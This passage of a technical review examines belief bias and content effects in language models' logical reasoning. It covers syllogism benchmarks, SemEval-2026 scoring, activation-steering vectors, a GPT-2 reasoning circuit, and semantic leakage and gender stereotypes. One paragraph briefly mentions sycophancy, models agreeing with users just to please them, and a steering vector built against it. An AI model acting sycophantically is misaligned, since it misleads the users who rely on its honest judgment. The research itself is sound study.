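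Ozeki and colleagues also tested syllogisms and if-then arguments about obligations. Three of the five models did better when the content fitted common sense, Llama 3.1 did better when the content contradicted it, and Llama 3.3 did equally well in both cases. GPT-4o did worse on the two if-then patterns with negation than on the two without it, and each pair has one valid and one invalid pattern. In the valid pattern with negation, the premises are "if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments" and that she need not submit them, and it follows that she is not a first-year student. The invalid pattern starts from the same rule and concludes that she need not submit assignments because she is not a first-year student.

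Some of the errors are open to dispute. GPT-4o answered that "you must take care of your health" does not imply "you can choose to take care of your health", because "can choose" suggests that it is optional. The answer key marks this wrong because it treats "can choose" as simple permission. Models also tended to accept that if you must tell the truth, you must tell the truth or lie. This inference is valid in the standard logic of obligation, but the key is based on ordinary intuition and marks it invalid.

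### A competition to separate form from content

Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval, a series of language processing competitions, was about content effects. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so a system should answer "invalid". The 960 English syllogisms mentioned earlier were for training, and the organisers ranked the English entries on 191 new ones. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises or used eleven more languages.

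The competition's content effect, as noted earlier, counts gaps in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments as well as between plausible and implausible ones. It averages the two kinds and ignores the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps cannot cancel. The score then combines the result with accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

The score uses accuracy as a percentage and the content effect ($CE$) in percentage points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 for its own system. Dividing the accuracy by $1 + \ln(1 + 3.21)$, or about 2.44, gives a score of 39.1. Entering the content effect as the fraction 0.0321 would give 92.4 instead.

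A single wrong answer can lower the score sharply. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard, on which a team with one wrong answer in 191 (99.48% accuracy) scored only 57.68. A team with four wrong answers scored 95.81, because its errors were spread almost evenly over the four groups and its content effect was 0.02.

Chance alone also produces a content effect. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy $a$ in every group and each group has $N$ problems. The difference between two groups' measured accuracies then varies around zero with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{2a(1-a)/N}$ percentage points. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that, so

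$$E[CE] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

With 48 problems per group, an unbiased model that is 98% accurate would have an average content effect of about 2.3 and a score below 50. The UFAL-CUNI team simulated such models and found that only four entries in the English task had a content effect significantly different from that of the simulated models.

### Models alone and models with a logic program

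Several leading teams used a language model only to work out an argument's form. Muhamad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in standard sentences such as "All A are B", and a short program then checked the result against a table of the 24 valid forms of syllogism. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar system, and both systems got every English syllogism right. The UFAL-CUNI team instead had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate arguments into logical formulas for Prover9, a program that searches for proofs.

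Other teams relied on training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arguments in which abstract placeholders replaced the names of real things. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a much smaller text classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of them generated by a program covering all 256 possible forms. Some of these used gibberish instead of real nouns. The classifier scored perfectly on the English test, even without the extra penalty for bias they had designed.

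| System | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with table of valid forms (Muhamad and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Small trained classifier (Shaikh and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone (Muhamad and colleagues) | 98.43 | 2.13 | 46 |
| Trained Qwen2.5 7B (Li and colleagues) | 96.34 | 2.15 | 45 |
| Qwen3 4B with Prover9 (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*) | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39 |

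The logic program Prover9 made a large difference for a small model. On 500 of the training problems, Qwen3 4B alone was 84.17% accurate with a content effect of 14.67, about four times what chance would produce at that accuracy. With Prover9, accuracy rose to 95.83% and the content effect fell to 2.28. When the model translated the arguments into formulas and judged the formulas itself, it was only 79.22% accurate. The model could usually work out the form of an argument but was much less reliable at deciding what followed from it.

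A logic program's accuracy depends on how well arguments are translated for it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* used the logic program Z3, which was 74.7% accurate on its own. The language model that prepared its input sometimes misread sentences like "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. Such mistakes usually make a valid argument invalid but seldom do the reverse, so Z3 judged about 98% of invalid arguments correctly and only about half of valid ones.

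Its content effect on the competition's measure was 26.28, even though Z3 has no access to the meaning of the words. Almost all of this came from the gap between valid and invalid arguments. Its content effect was about −0.02 by the formula in the first section, which measures only the effect of plausibility. The FregeLogic team's group of five language-model classifiers, which used Llama 4 and Qwen3 32B, scored 3.39 on the competition's measure and only about 0.01 by that formula. A high score on the competition's measure therefore doesn't necessarily indicate belief bias.

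The result for Gemini 3 Flash alone is the most relevant to recent large models, although newer models have since appeared. Its content effect of 2.13 is about what chance would produce in an unbiased model with the same accuracy. With irrelevant premises added, accuracy fell to 95.78% and the content effect rose to 5.0, where chance would produce about 3.3. Results from one small model don't establish how every frontier reasoning model behaves, and longer or harder arguments may still reveal a bias. But the large content effects of Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 no longer reliably predict how a current model will judge a simple syllogism.

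Even the remaining mistakes are not clearly due to belief. Muhamad and colleagues give one example of plausibility bias, in which Gemini accepted the argument that since no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, some vehicles are bikes. The answer key lists this argument as invalid. But the competition follows Aristotle in assuming that "all A are B" implies that some A exist, and on that assumption the second premise alone proves the conclusion. The UFAL-CUNI team found a similar argument about birds, which is listed as invalid because it lacks the standard structure of a syllogism. Among the 500 training problems the team examined, its system's answer differed from the key in 21, and the team judged the key to be plainly wrong in 10 of those.

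Many of Gemini's errors in other languages came from misreading. In one Spanish problem, it interpreted a premise meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" as "no key is an object", so it rejected a valid conclusion.

### What a human-like error pattern proves

Some critics take models' reliance on content as evidence that they do not reason at all. Lampinen and colleagues trace this view to the idea that reasoning means manipulating symbols without regard to what they stand for. By that standard, the students who accepted bad arguments about cigarettes were not reasoning either, and neither are most people who attempt the card problem. A critic who accepts this would need some other way to distinguish models from people.

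The critics also treat a partial influence of content as a complete one. The hypothetical reader in the previous section, who had a lower threshold for believable conclusions, showed a content effect of 0.41 but still accepted many more valid arguments than invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. If a model does the same with arguments that use the same terms, how the premises connect must be affecting its answers. That is inference in the thin sense used here, mixed with a bias. The critics have a better case against a model like Chinchilla, whose answers to syllogisms depended mainly on content.

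Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models, since people show content effects too. The comparison with people shows that a content effect doesn't rule out reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model reasons. A program that ignored the premises and rated only the conclusion would also prefer believable conclusions. Evidence for inference has to come from the difference validity makes when believability stays the same.

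A model might also show human-like errors because it learned them from people. Lampinen and colleagues consider two ways training could produce content effects. A model could copy the bad arguments in its training text, or it could learn that most statements in that text are true, so favouring believable conclusions helps it predict what comes next. In the second case, people and models would have similar biases because the same shortcut is useful to both.

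The card problem offers some evidence against simple copying, since models made different mistakes from people and were more accurate. But the mistakes depended partly on the scoring method, and a model could also do better than most people by copying textbook explanations of the problem, which its training text may include. The competition entries are also inconclusive, because training on placeholders or gibberish might reduce a habit of copying errors, but it might just as well teach a model that believability is no longer useful.

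A more direct test would be to train a model on text with the usual true statements but no faulty arguments. If the model still favoured believable conclusions, copied errors could not be the cause. Lampinen and colleagues suggest similar experiments, in which researchers change the training data and see whether content effects appear. Even then, the origin of a bias would not show whether the model infers, since people who pick up bad habits of argument from one another can still follow a proof.

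The absence of a content effect is just as hard to interpret. The program that Muhamad and colleagues used to check arguments has no content effect, since it only looks up an argument's form in a table. It meets the thin definition of inference for standard syllogisms, because changing how the premises connect changes its answer. But under the competition's own assumption, the conclusion of the argument about bikes and vehicles follows from the second premise. Gemini, which supposedly has a plausibility bias, accepted this argument, while the program rejects it because it has no entry in the table.

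## Plausibility and validity inside the model

A model that accepts an invalid argument for a believable conclusion may have no way of checking validity, or it may check validity but still change its answer because the conclusion is plausible. The answers can look the same in both cases, so researchers have searched for the difference in the model's activations. This requires public weights, so they mostly study small open models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

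### Ten models and 1,280 syllogisms

Bertolazzi and colleagues, who built the steering vectors described in the first section, used 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 possible pairs of premises. The terms come from ten sets, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are true ("some dogs are canines") and half are false ("some dogs are cats"). They tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and set aside 30% of the syllogisms for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, with the four groups weighted equally in the averages.

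| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Average | 81.6 | 94.6 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

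For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the formula from the first section gives

$$CE = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(1.000 - 0.609) + (0.980 - 0.675)\Big] = 0.348$$

Qwen3-14B's bias consists almost entirely of rejecting valid arguments for false conclusions. Believability changed its accuracy by 36 points on valid arguments and only 6 on invalid ones, whereas the students in 1983 showed the larger effect on invalid arguments. Its sensitivity, $d'$, is about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones. A different threshold for believable conclusions would not produce that gap, though these figures would change noticeably if a few answers differed in the groups with accuracy near 100%.

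Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 with direct answering and from −0.01 to 0.15 with chain of thought. Chain of thought did not reduce it for Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.06 both ways. The figures for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought disagree slightly. The printed content effect is 0.014, but the four accuracies in the table give 0.018, and the paper's appendix has 0.017, with an average accuracy of 98.5%. With roughly 100 problems in each group, all three values are indistinguishable from zero.

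### A direction for "valid" and a direction for "true"

The validity and plausibility vectors are each a difference in means, one group's average activations minus another's. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed them at every layer, using the last token before the answer. For the validity vector, they grouped arguments by the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct, and they based the plausibility vector on the model's answers about single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines".

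They tested whether each vector could reverse the model's original answer. If the model had called an argument invalid, they added the validity vector, and if it had called it valid, they subtracted it. A vector's steering power is the proportion of answers that flip. In early layers almost no answers flipped, while in some late layers nearly all did, for both vectors and with or without chain of thought. The intervention is strong because each vector is as long as the distance between the two averages, so adding the validity vector moves a typical "invalid" case to where the typical "valid" case lies.

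The angle between the two vectors shows how much they overlap. Its cosine is

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{validity}} \cdot v_{\text{plausibility}}}{\lVert v_{\text{validity}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{plausibility}} \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. For the two models in the table, the average similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.53 to 0.64, or an angle of 50 to 58 degrees. The researchers also built vectors for two other distinctions, harmless against harmful requests and broader against narrower categories. One had a similarity to validity of 0.10 to 0.13 and the other −0.12 to −0.17. The category task used the same ten sets of terms as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary does not explain the overlap.

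The vectors also worked on each other's tasks. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the plausibility vector flipped more than three quarters of the validity judgments and the validity vector did the same to judgments of truth. In Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen model, the figure was about half.

A regression linked the overlap to behaviour. Bertolazzi and colleagues used 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and way of answering, and allowed each model its own baseline. Leaving out those baselines, the fitted equation is

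$$CE \approx -0.260 + 0.557\,s + 0.188\,d$$

where $d$ is 1 for direct answering and 0 for chain of thought. A rise of 0.1 in similarity predicts a rise of about 0.06 in the content effect, while a switch from chain of thought to direct answering predicts a rise of 0.19. The 95% interval for the similarity coefficient is wide, from 0.10 to 1.01. The 57 combinations also come from only ten models in three families, so they amount to much less than 57 separate pieces of evidence. And a correlation across models leaves open whether the overlap causes the bias.

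### A general "yes"

"Valid" and "true" both express approval, so a vector that made a model more likely to approve of anything would raise the rate of both answers and appear in both differences in means. The control tasks only partly rule this out, because "broader" and "narrower" don't express approval or disapproval, and "harmless", which comes closer, expresses approval of a request rather than a claim.

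Other papers report similar vectors. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a difference-in-means vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users just to please them. On balanced questions of opinion, it cut agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%, so it mostly suppressed agreement in general. Testing only one side would have made the vector look precise. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related problem with a direction for truth. Pushing the model one way along it made the model more accurate when the true answer was 1 and less accurate when it was 0, and pushing it the other way did the opposite. A bias towards one answer would produce the same pattern.

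*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of the missing control. The experimenters added their vectors while the model answered unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. For syllogisms, one could add the plausibility vector while the model answers arithmetic questions. One could also ask whether an argument is *invalid*, in which case a vector for validity should make "no" more likely and a vector for approval should make "yes" more likely.

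Sorting by the model's own answers raises another difficulty, because the vector may represent whichever answer the model is about to give. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions named after concepts such as correctness largely follow the probability the model assigns to each answer. In one experiment on Gemma 3 4B, they built a vector to favour correct answers. It favoured the correct answer when the model already gave that answer more probability, but favoured a wrong answer when that one was initially more probable. They tested correctness, social bias and safety, not logical validity. If their account extends to syllogisms, the overlap between "valid" and "true" could partly be a shared representation of which answer is more probable.

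### The debiasing vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the truth questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. They chose the layer that most reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B with direct answering, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while average accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

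When the four groups have equal weight, accuracy on the easy problems, where belief and logic agree, is the average accuracy plus half the content effect. Accuracy on the hard problems, where they conflict, is the average minus half the content effect. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 64% to 79% on the hard problems but fell from 99% to 86% on the easy ones, so the model became less biased without becoming much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

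The paper reports a far better result for Qwen3-14B, with accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70% and the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043. But the paper's main table also gives 96.70% as this model's chain-of-thought accuracy, which could be a coincidence. If the figure is right, accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions must have risen from 61% to at least 89%, which is possible but very unlike the result for the larger model. Until someone confirms the accuracy figure, the fall in the content effect is safer to rely on than the rise in accuracy.

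### Less bias with the same overlap

Chain of thought removed most of the behavioural bias, but the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors did not differ significantly between direct answering and chain of thought across the models ($p = 0.625$). Each vector could also still flip judgments on the other's task. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not explain this.

One possible explanation is that the overlap lets plausibility affect the verdict, but only when the argument itself has left the verdict uncertain. Let $e$ be how far the argument pushes the model towards "valid" (positive) or "invalid" (negative), and let $b$ be the push from the conclusion's plausibility along its own direction. If the directions have similarity $s$, the verdict depends on the sign of

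$$e + s\,b$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.6 and an unbelievable conclusion contributes $b = -1$. A valid argument with $e = 0.5$ then scores −0.1, and the model calls it invalid. If chain of thought raises $e$ to 2, the score is 1.4 and the model calls the argument valid, even though the overlap is the same. Plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations fit this account, since the "valid" and "invalid" groups were further apart with chain of thought and had fewer borderline cases. Steering with the full plausibility vector cannot test the account, because it is strong enough to flip confident answers too. An experimenter could instead add the vector in small steps and measure how much is needed to flip each answer. If the account is right, flipping an answer should take more of the vector after chain of thought.

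The timing of the measurement might also matter. By the last token, a chain of thought has often already stated whether the conclusion follows, so the activations may only reflect the model copying that written verdict. If so, the overlap comes from the step that produces the answer word, and the bias arises earlier. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest tracing both representations through the whole chain of thought.

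Chain of thought does not reliably remove the bias in other experiments either. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* found that adding reasoning steps to the worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.83 to 10.11 on the competition's measure. The test used only 200 problems, so chance could explain part of the rise.

### Why the two might overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap comes from training text. When people write valid arguments, they mostly use premises they think are true, so the text probably contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. A model trained on it would gain little from representing "follows from the premises" separately from "is true".

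Researchers could test this by training small models from scratch on two sets of text that differ only in their arguments. The first set would contain valid arguments with true conclusions and invalid arguments with false ones. The second would contain the same number of arguments, but with truth and validity unrelated. If the conjecture is right, both the similarity and the content effect should be lower in models trained on the second set. If the content effect fell while the similarity stayed the same, the similarity would be a poor explanation of the effect. Training from scratch matters because extra training on a finished model might only teach it to ignore plausibility when it answers.

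The word "valid" might also cause some of the overlap, because in everyday English a valid point is a good one. One of the three prompts in the regression has the model judge an argument's "logical soundness", which in logic requires true premises as well as validity. Researchers could measure how much of the overlap comes from wording by asking the model only whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are true.

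### A circuit that completes syllogisms

A model may have a separate procedure for validity even if its plausibility and validity directions overlap at the last token. When the conclusion was unbelievable, Qwen3-14B accepted 61% of valid arguments but only 3% of invalid ones. Plausibility can't explain that difference, so some earlier computation in the model must depend on how the premises connect.

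Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such a procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019. They gave it incomplete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities of the correct completion, C, and of B. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of components that does a particular job. The components here were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

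Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on an intact argument and then on a damaged one, in which a new letter replaced the second B so the premises no longer connected. They reran the damaged argument with one component's activations copied from the intact run. If the model's preference for C returned, that component carried information about the connection.

In the first step of the circuit, some heads respond to the phrase "A are B" in the first premise by pushing the model to repeat B after the second "A are", which is wrong. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and one head in the middle of the network uses this to suppress B. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction. The initial push towards B comes from repetition and doesn't need the second premise, so the model must override an association to get the right answer.

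To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced each chosen head's output with its average. When the terms were letters, disabling the circuit's heads weakened the preference for C, and keeping only those heads restored the original performance. They then repeated the tests with words, using 90 arguments in each set. The circuit was still necessary, and on its own it recovered much of the performance when the premises were true, as in "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal". It failed to do so when premises were false, such as "all people are blond". The model must have been relying on other heads, which Kim and colleagues take to carry knowledge about the world.

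Changing only the subject gave more direct evidence. Replacing "men" should not affect the choice between "humans" and "mortal", because the subject is equally irrelevant to both. In arguments that used letters instead of words, the change made no difference on average. In arguments that used words, the log-odds of the right answer fell by 0.66, roughly halving the odds, though the effect varied a lot between arguments. Familiar links between particular words had therefore been supporting some correct answers.

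The circuit meets the thin definition of inference because its output changes when the premises no longer connect, but it is much narrower than an ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A rule that suppresses whichever term the premises share would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms, all valid, and accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. It reached 60% on only four forms, and on those the circuit was both necessary and sufficient.

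Slightly newer models did better but showed the same order of difficulty. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 100% of the arguments with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones, and its heads behaved similarly. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 100%, 99% and 90%, but suppressed the shared term at a different position in the text.

### Steering against the content effect

If a model has usable information about validity but plausibility interferes with its answers, changing its activations should make it more accurate. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, used 2,400 to compute the steering vectors and tested on another 2,400. They changed the activations about three quarters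 of the way through the network because simple classifiers trained on the activations identified validity and plausibility best there.

Their vector was the average activation when the model judged an argument correctly minus the average when it judged one incorrectly. They multiplied it by a strength between −3 and 3 and kept the strength with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. The table gives some of the results with direct answering.

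| Model and method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed strength | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed strength | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed strength | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed strength | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed strength | 77.8 | 77.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
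| Llama 3.2 3B, K-CAST | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |

These content effects are in percentage points and, like those in the SemEval competition, include gaps in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that answered "valid" to everything would score 50 on this measure and 0 on the formula that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. Llama 3.2 1B, with an accuracy of 58% and a content effect of 44, may well have been giving one answer most of the time. If so, steering could improve both its accuracy and its content effect just by balancing how often it gives each answer.

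The effect of the vector's sign supports that suspicion. Negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive ones improved it on invalid arguments. A general bias towards answering "valid" or "invalid" would have this effect. A vector that made the model ignore plausibility should have helped with both valid-unbelievable and invalid-believable arguments at once.

K-CAST, the method in the table's last row, uses this push deliberately. It finds the training arguments whose stored activations are most similar to a new argument's, then steers the model towards "valid" if most of them are valid and towards "invalid" otherwise. The rise in accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B, from 77.8% to 92.6%, means that its activations contained information about the argument that its answers did not fully reflect, though this information may have been only the argument's form. The stored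 arguments come with correct labels and use the same list of forms as the test, so K-CAST could work by recognising a form and looking up its validity.

Transfer to other tasks was mixed. With vectors computed from syllogisms, Llama 3.2 1B improved from 49.6% to 53.6% on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, while Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. A vector that strengthened logical reasoning in general should not have lowered Gemma's score.

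*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small added network. The network takes the model's activations for an argument about, for example, flowers and water, and predicts what they would have been if letters had replaced the nouns. The method then blends this prediction into the model's activations. A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap between problems where belief and logic agree and problems where they conflict. The average score of six models on English syllogisms was 58.1 without steering, 72.0 with chain of thought and 97.0 with the added network. Chain of thought raised Mistral 7B's score only from 30.2 to 34.3.

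The result of 97.0 is impressive, but it is unclear how much of the reasoning the original model does. During training, the target for each argument was an abstract argument that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly. Training also pushed predictions away from arguments of the opposite validity. The added network could therefore have learned to classify validity on its own and pass on the answer.

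### Evidence for a separate procedure

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) avoid that problem by removing information from a model without adding a new network. They searched each layer for the smallest set of directions that could support logical judgments on its own. They kept the activations along those directions, replaced everything else at that layer with an average, and let the later layers run as usual. The task was to judge if-then arguments. For example, "the desk is cool" does not follow from "the desk is pink" and "if the desk is cool, then it is pink".

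Keeping only two of the 4,096 directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or a single direction at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B, preserved logical accuracy but badly damaged factual knowledge, memory for words and multiplication. Removing only these directions reduced logical accuracy to about chance and left the other abilities largely intact. The directions came from arguments in ordinary English, but they worked equally well for arguments made of invented words, where no conclusion is plausible or implausible.

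This is stronger evidence than an overlap between two vectors, and it partly addresses the concern that the directions encode a general "yes". The models replied "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, and used the same labels for some of the factual questions. If the directions had only encoded a preference for "1", removing them should have made those answers worse too.

However, a single direction is more likely to hold the result of a logical judgment than the whole procedure. Both layers are close to where a simple classifier can first read validity from the activations, so the models may have done most of the computation before those layers. The factual questions also asked the models to choose between answers rather than judge whether one statement was true, so a direction shared by "valid" and "true" could have gone undetected. One test would be to remove the two logical directions from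 Qwen3-8B, which had a content effect of 0.218 with direct answering among the ten models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, and ask it whether all evergreens are pines. If it could still judge truth, its procedure for judging validity would be more separate from its judgments of truth than the overlapping vectors suggest.

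## Irrelevant words that steer what a model says

When the prompt was "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". It also wrote that a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. These prompts have no correct answer, unlike a syllogism, where associations can lead a model away from the correct one. Researchers can still measure the influence of "yellow" or "koalas" by comparing what a model writes with and without the word.

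### Leak-Rate

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, collected these examples and introduced the term semantic leakage. They wrote 109 test prompts, each containing a concept that should not matter, such as koalas. Each test prompt has a control prompt without the concept, which for the koalas is just "His favorite food is". A separate program rates how similar in meaning each completion is to the concept, and the item gets a score:

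$$
\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test completion is closer to the concept} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equally close} \\ 0 & \text{if the control completion is closer} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose a model completes the control prompt with "pizza" and the test prompt with "eucalyptus leaves", and the program rates their similarity to "koalas" at 0.15 and 0.55. The item scores 1 because the test completion is closer to "koalas". If the model had written "pizza" both times, the item would have scored 0.5. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If a concept had no influence, the test and control completions would be closer to it about equally often, and the rate would be about 50%.

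Gonen and colleagues tested 13 GPT and Llama models and measured similarity with three programs. Average Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86%, and GPT-4o's were 77%, 70% and 85%. If the concept always wins on a fraction $p$ of items and has no effect on the rest, the Leak-Rate is $p + (1-p)/2$, so a rate of 75% would mean that the concept has an effect on half the items.

These rates don't estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose concepts with clear associations. The score also ignores the size of the difference, so a faint resemblance counts as much as an obvious one like eucalyptus. As a check, two people who did not know the purpose of the study judged which completion was more closely related to the concept. For the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, a little below the 71% to 77% from the programs.

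Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, points out another flaw in Leak-Rate. If a model reads that a house was painted green and then mentions "a green house", the measure counts a leak, even though the house is green. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on new prompts about colours. The smallest model leaked least, but the 3-billion-parameter model leaked more than the 7-billion one, mostly because it kept repeating the colour it had just read. The two smallest models often wrote the same continuation whatever the colour was, so a low Leak-Rate can mean that a model makes little use of its context, relevant or not.

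Gonen and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The table gives Leak-Rates from one of the three similarity programs.

| Model | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

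All the differences except the one for Llama 2 13B were statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may reward answers that seem less generic, and "eucalyptus leaves" is less generic than "pizza". If so, the training may not have strengthened the link between koalas and eucalyptus.

### Profiles of people

One could argue that the models' guesses are reasonable. People's tastes and jobs are somewhat related, and someone who loves yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Writers also tend to mention things for a reason. If a story opens with a man who likes koalas, koalas will probably come up again, and a model that predicts text well should assign them a higher probability.

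Some of the original examples are hard to defend in this way. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and a day later she stayed home because she had hurt part of her body. GPT-4o wrote that it was her ankle. People often hurt their ankles, so this one completion proves little. But if "feet" did affect the answer, it did so through its literal meaning, even though the idiom only means that she was nervous.

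Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models build a profile of a person. They wrote 246 prompts in several versions, including one where the concept belongs to the person in question ("Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is") and one where it belongs to someone else ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). They ran base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine models had a Leak-Rate above 50% when the concept belonged to someone else, and four leaked more in that version than in the same-person version.

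The prompt gives no information about Michael, so a profile of him cannot explain this. The other defence still applies, because a writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's favourite food presumably has a reason for that too.

### Walking past a shop

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes. They used 124 concepts associated with women or men, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. In the direct version of a prompt, "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." In the indirect version, "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." The researchers measured how probable the model found female words such as "She" and male words such as "He" as the next word, and compared the result with a control sentence about, for example, someone walking down the street:

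$$
\Delta LOR = \log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{concept}} - \log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{control}}
$$

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so that a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 in the direct version and 0.66 in the indirect one, which is 81% as large. These shifts mean that shopping at the store multiplied the odds of the stereotyped word by about 2.2, and walking past it by about 1.9.

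These figures come from only the four base models, because the instruction-tuned models gave such words almost no probability at that point in the text. The proportion ranged from 63% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% for Mistral 7B. The researchers also asked all nine models outright for the person's likely gender, and the indirect shift was 73% as large as the direct one. Mentioning a concept associated with women raised the rate of female answers from 14% to 35%.

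Chen and colleagues hold that an unbiased model would not favour either gender even in the direct version. That seems too strict, because most customers of cosmetics stores probably are women. By Bayes' rule, the shift in log-odds that a piece of evidence $E$ justifies is

$$
\log\frac{P(E \mid \text{woman})}{P(E \mid \text{man})}
$$

Suppose women are four times as likely as men to shop at the store, but equally likely to walk past it. The shift should then be $\log 4$, or about 1.39, for the shopper and 0 for the passer-by. In reality, walking past the store may be weak evidence of gender, but surely much weaker than shopping there. The two observed shifts are nearly equal, which is therefore better evidence of associative influence than either shift alone.

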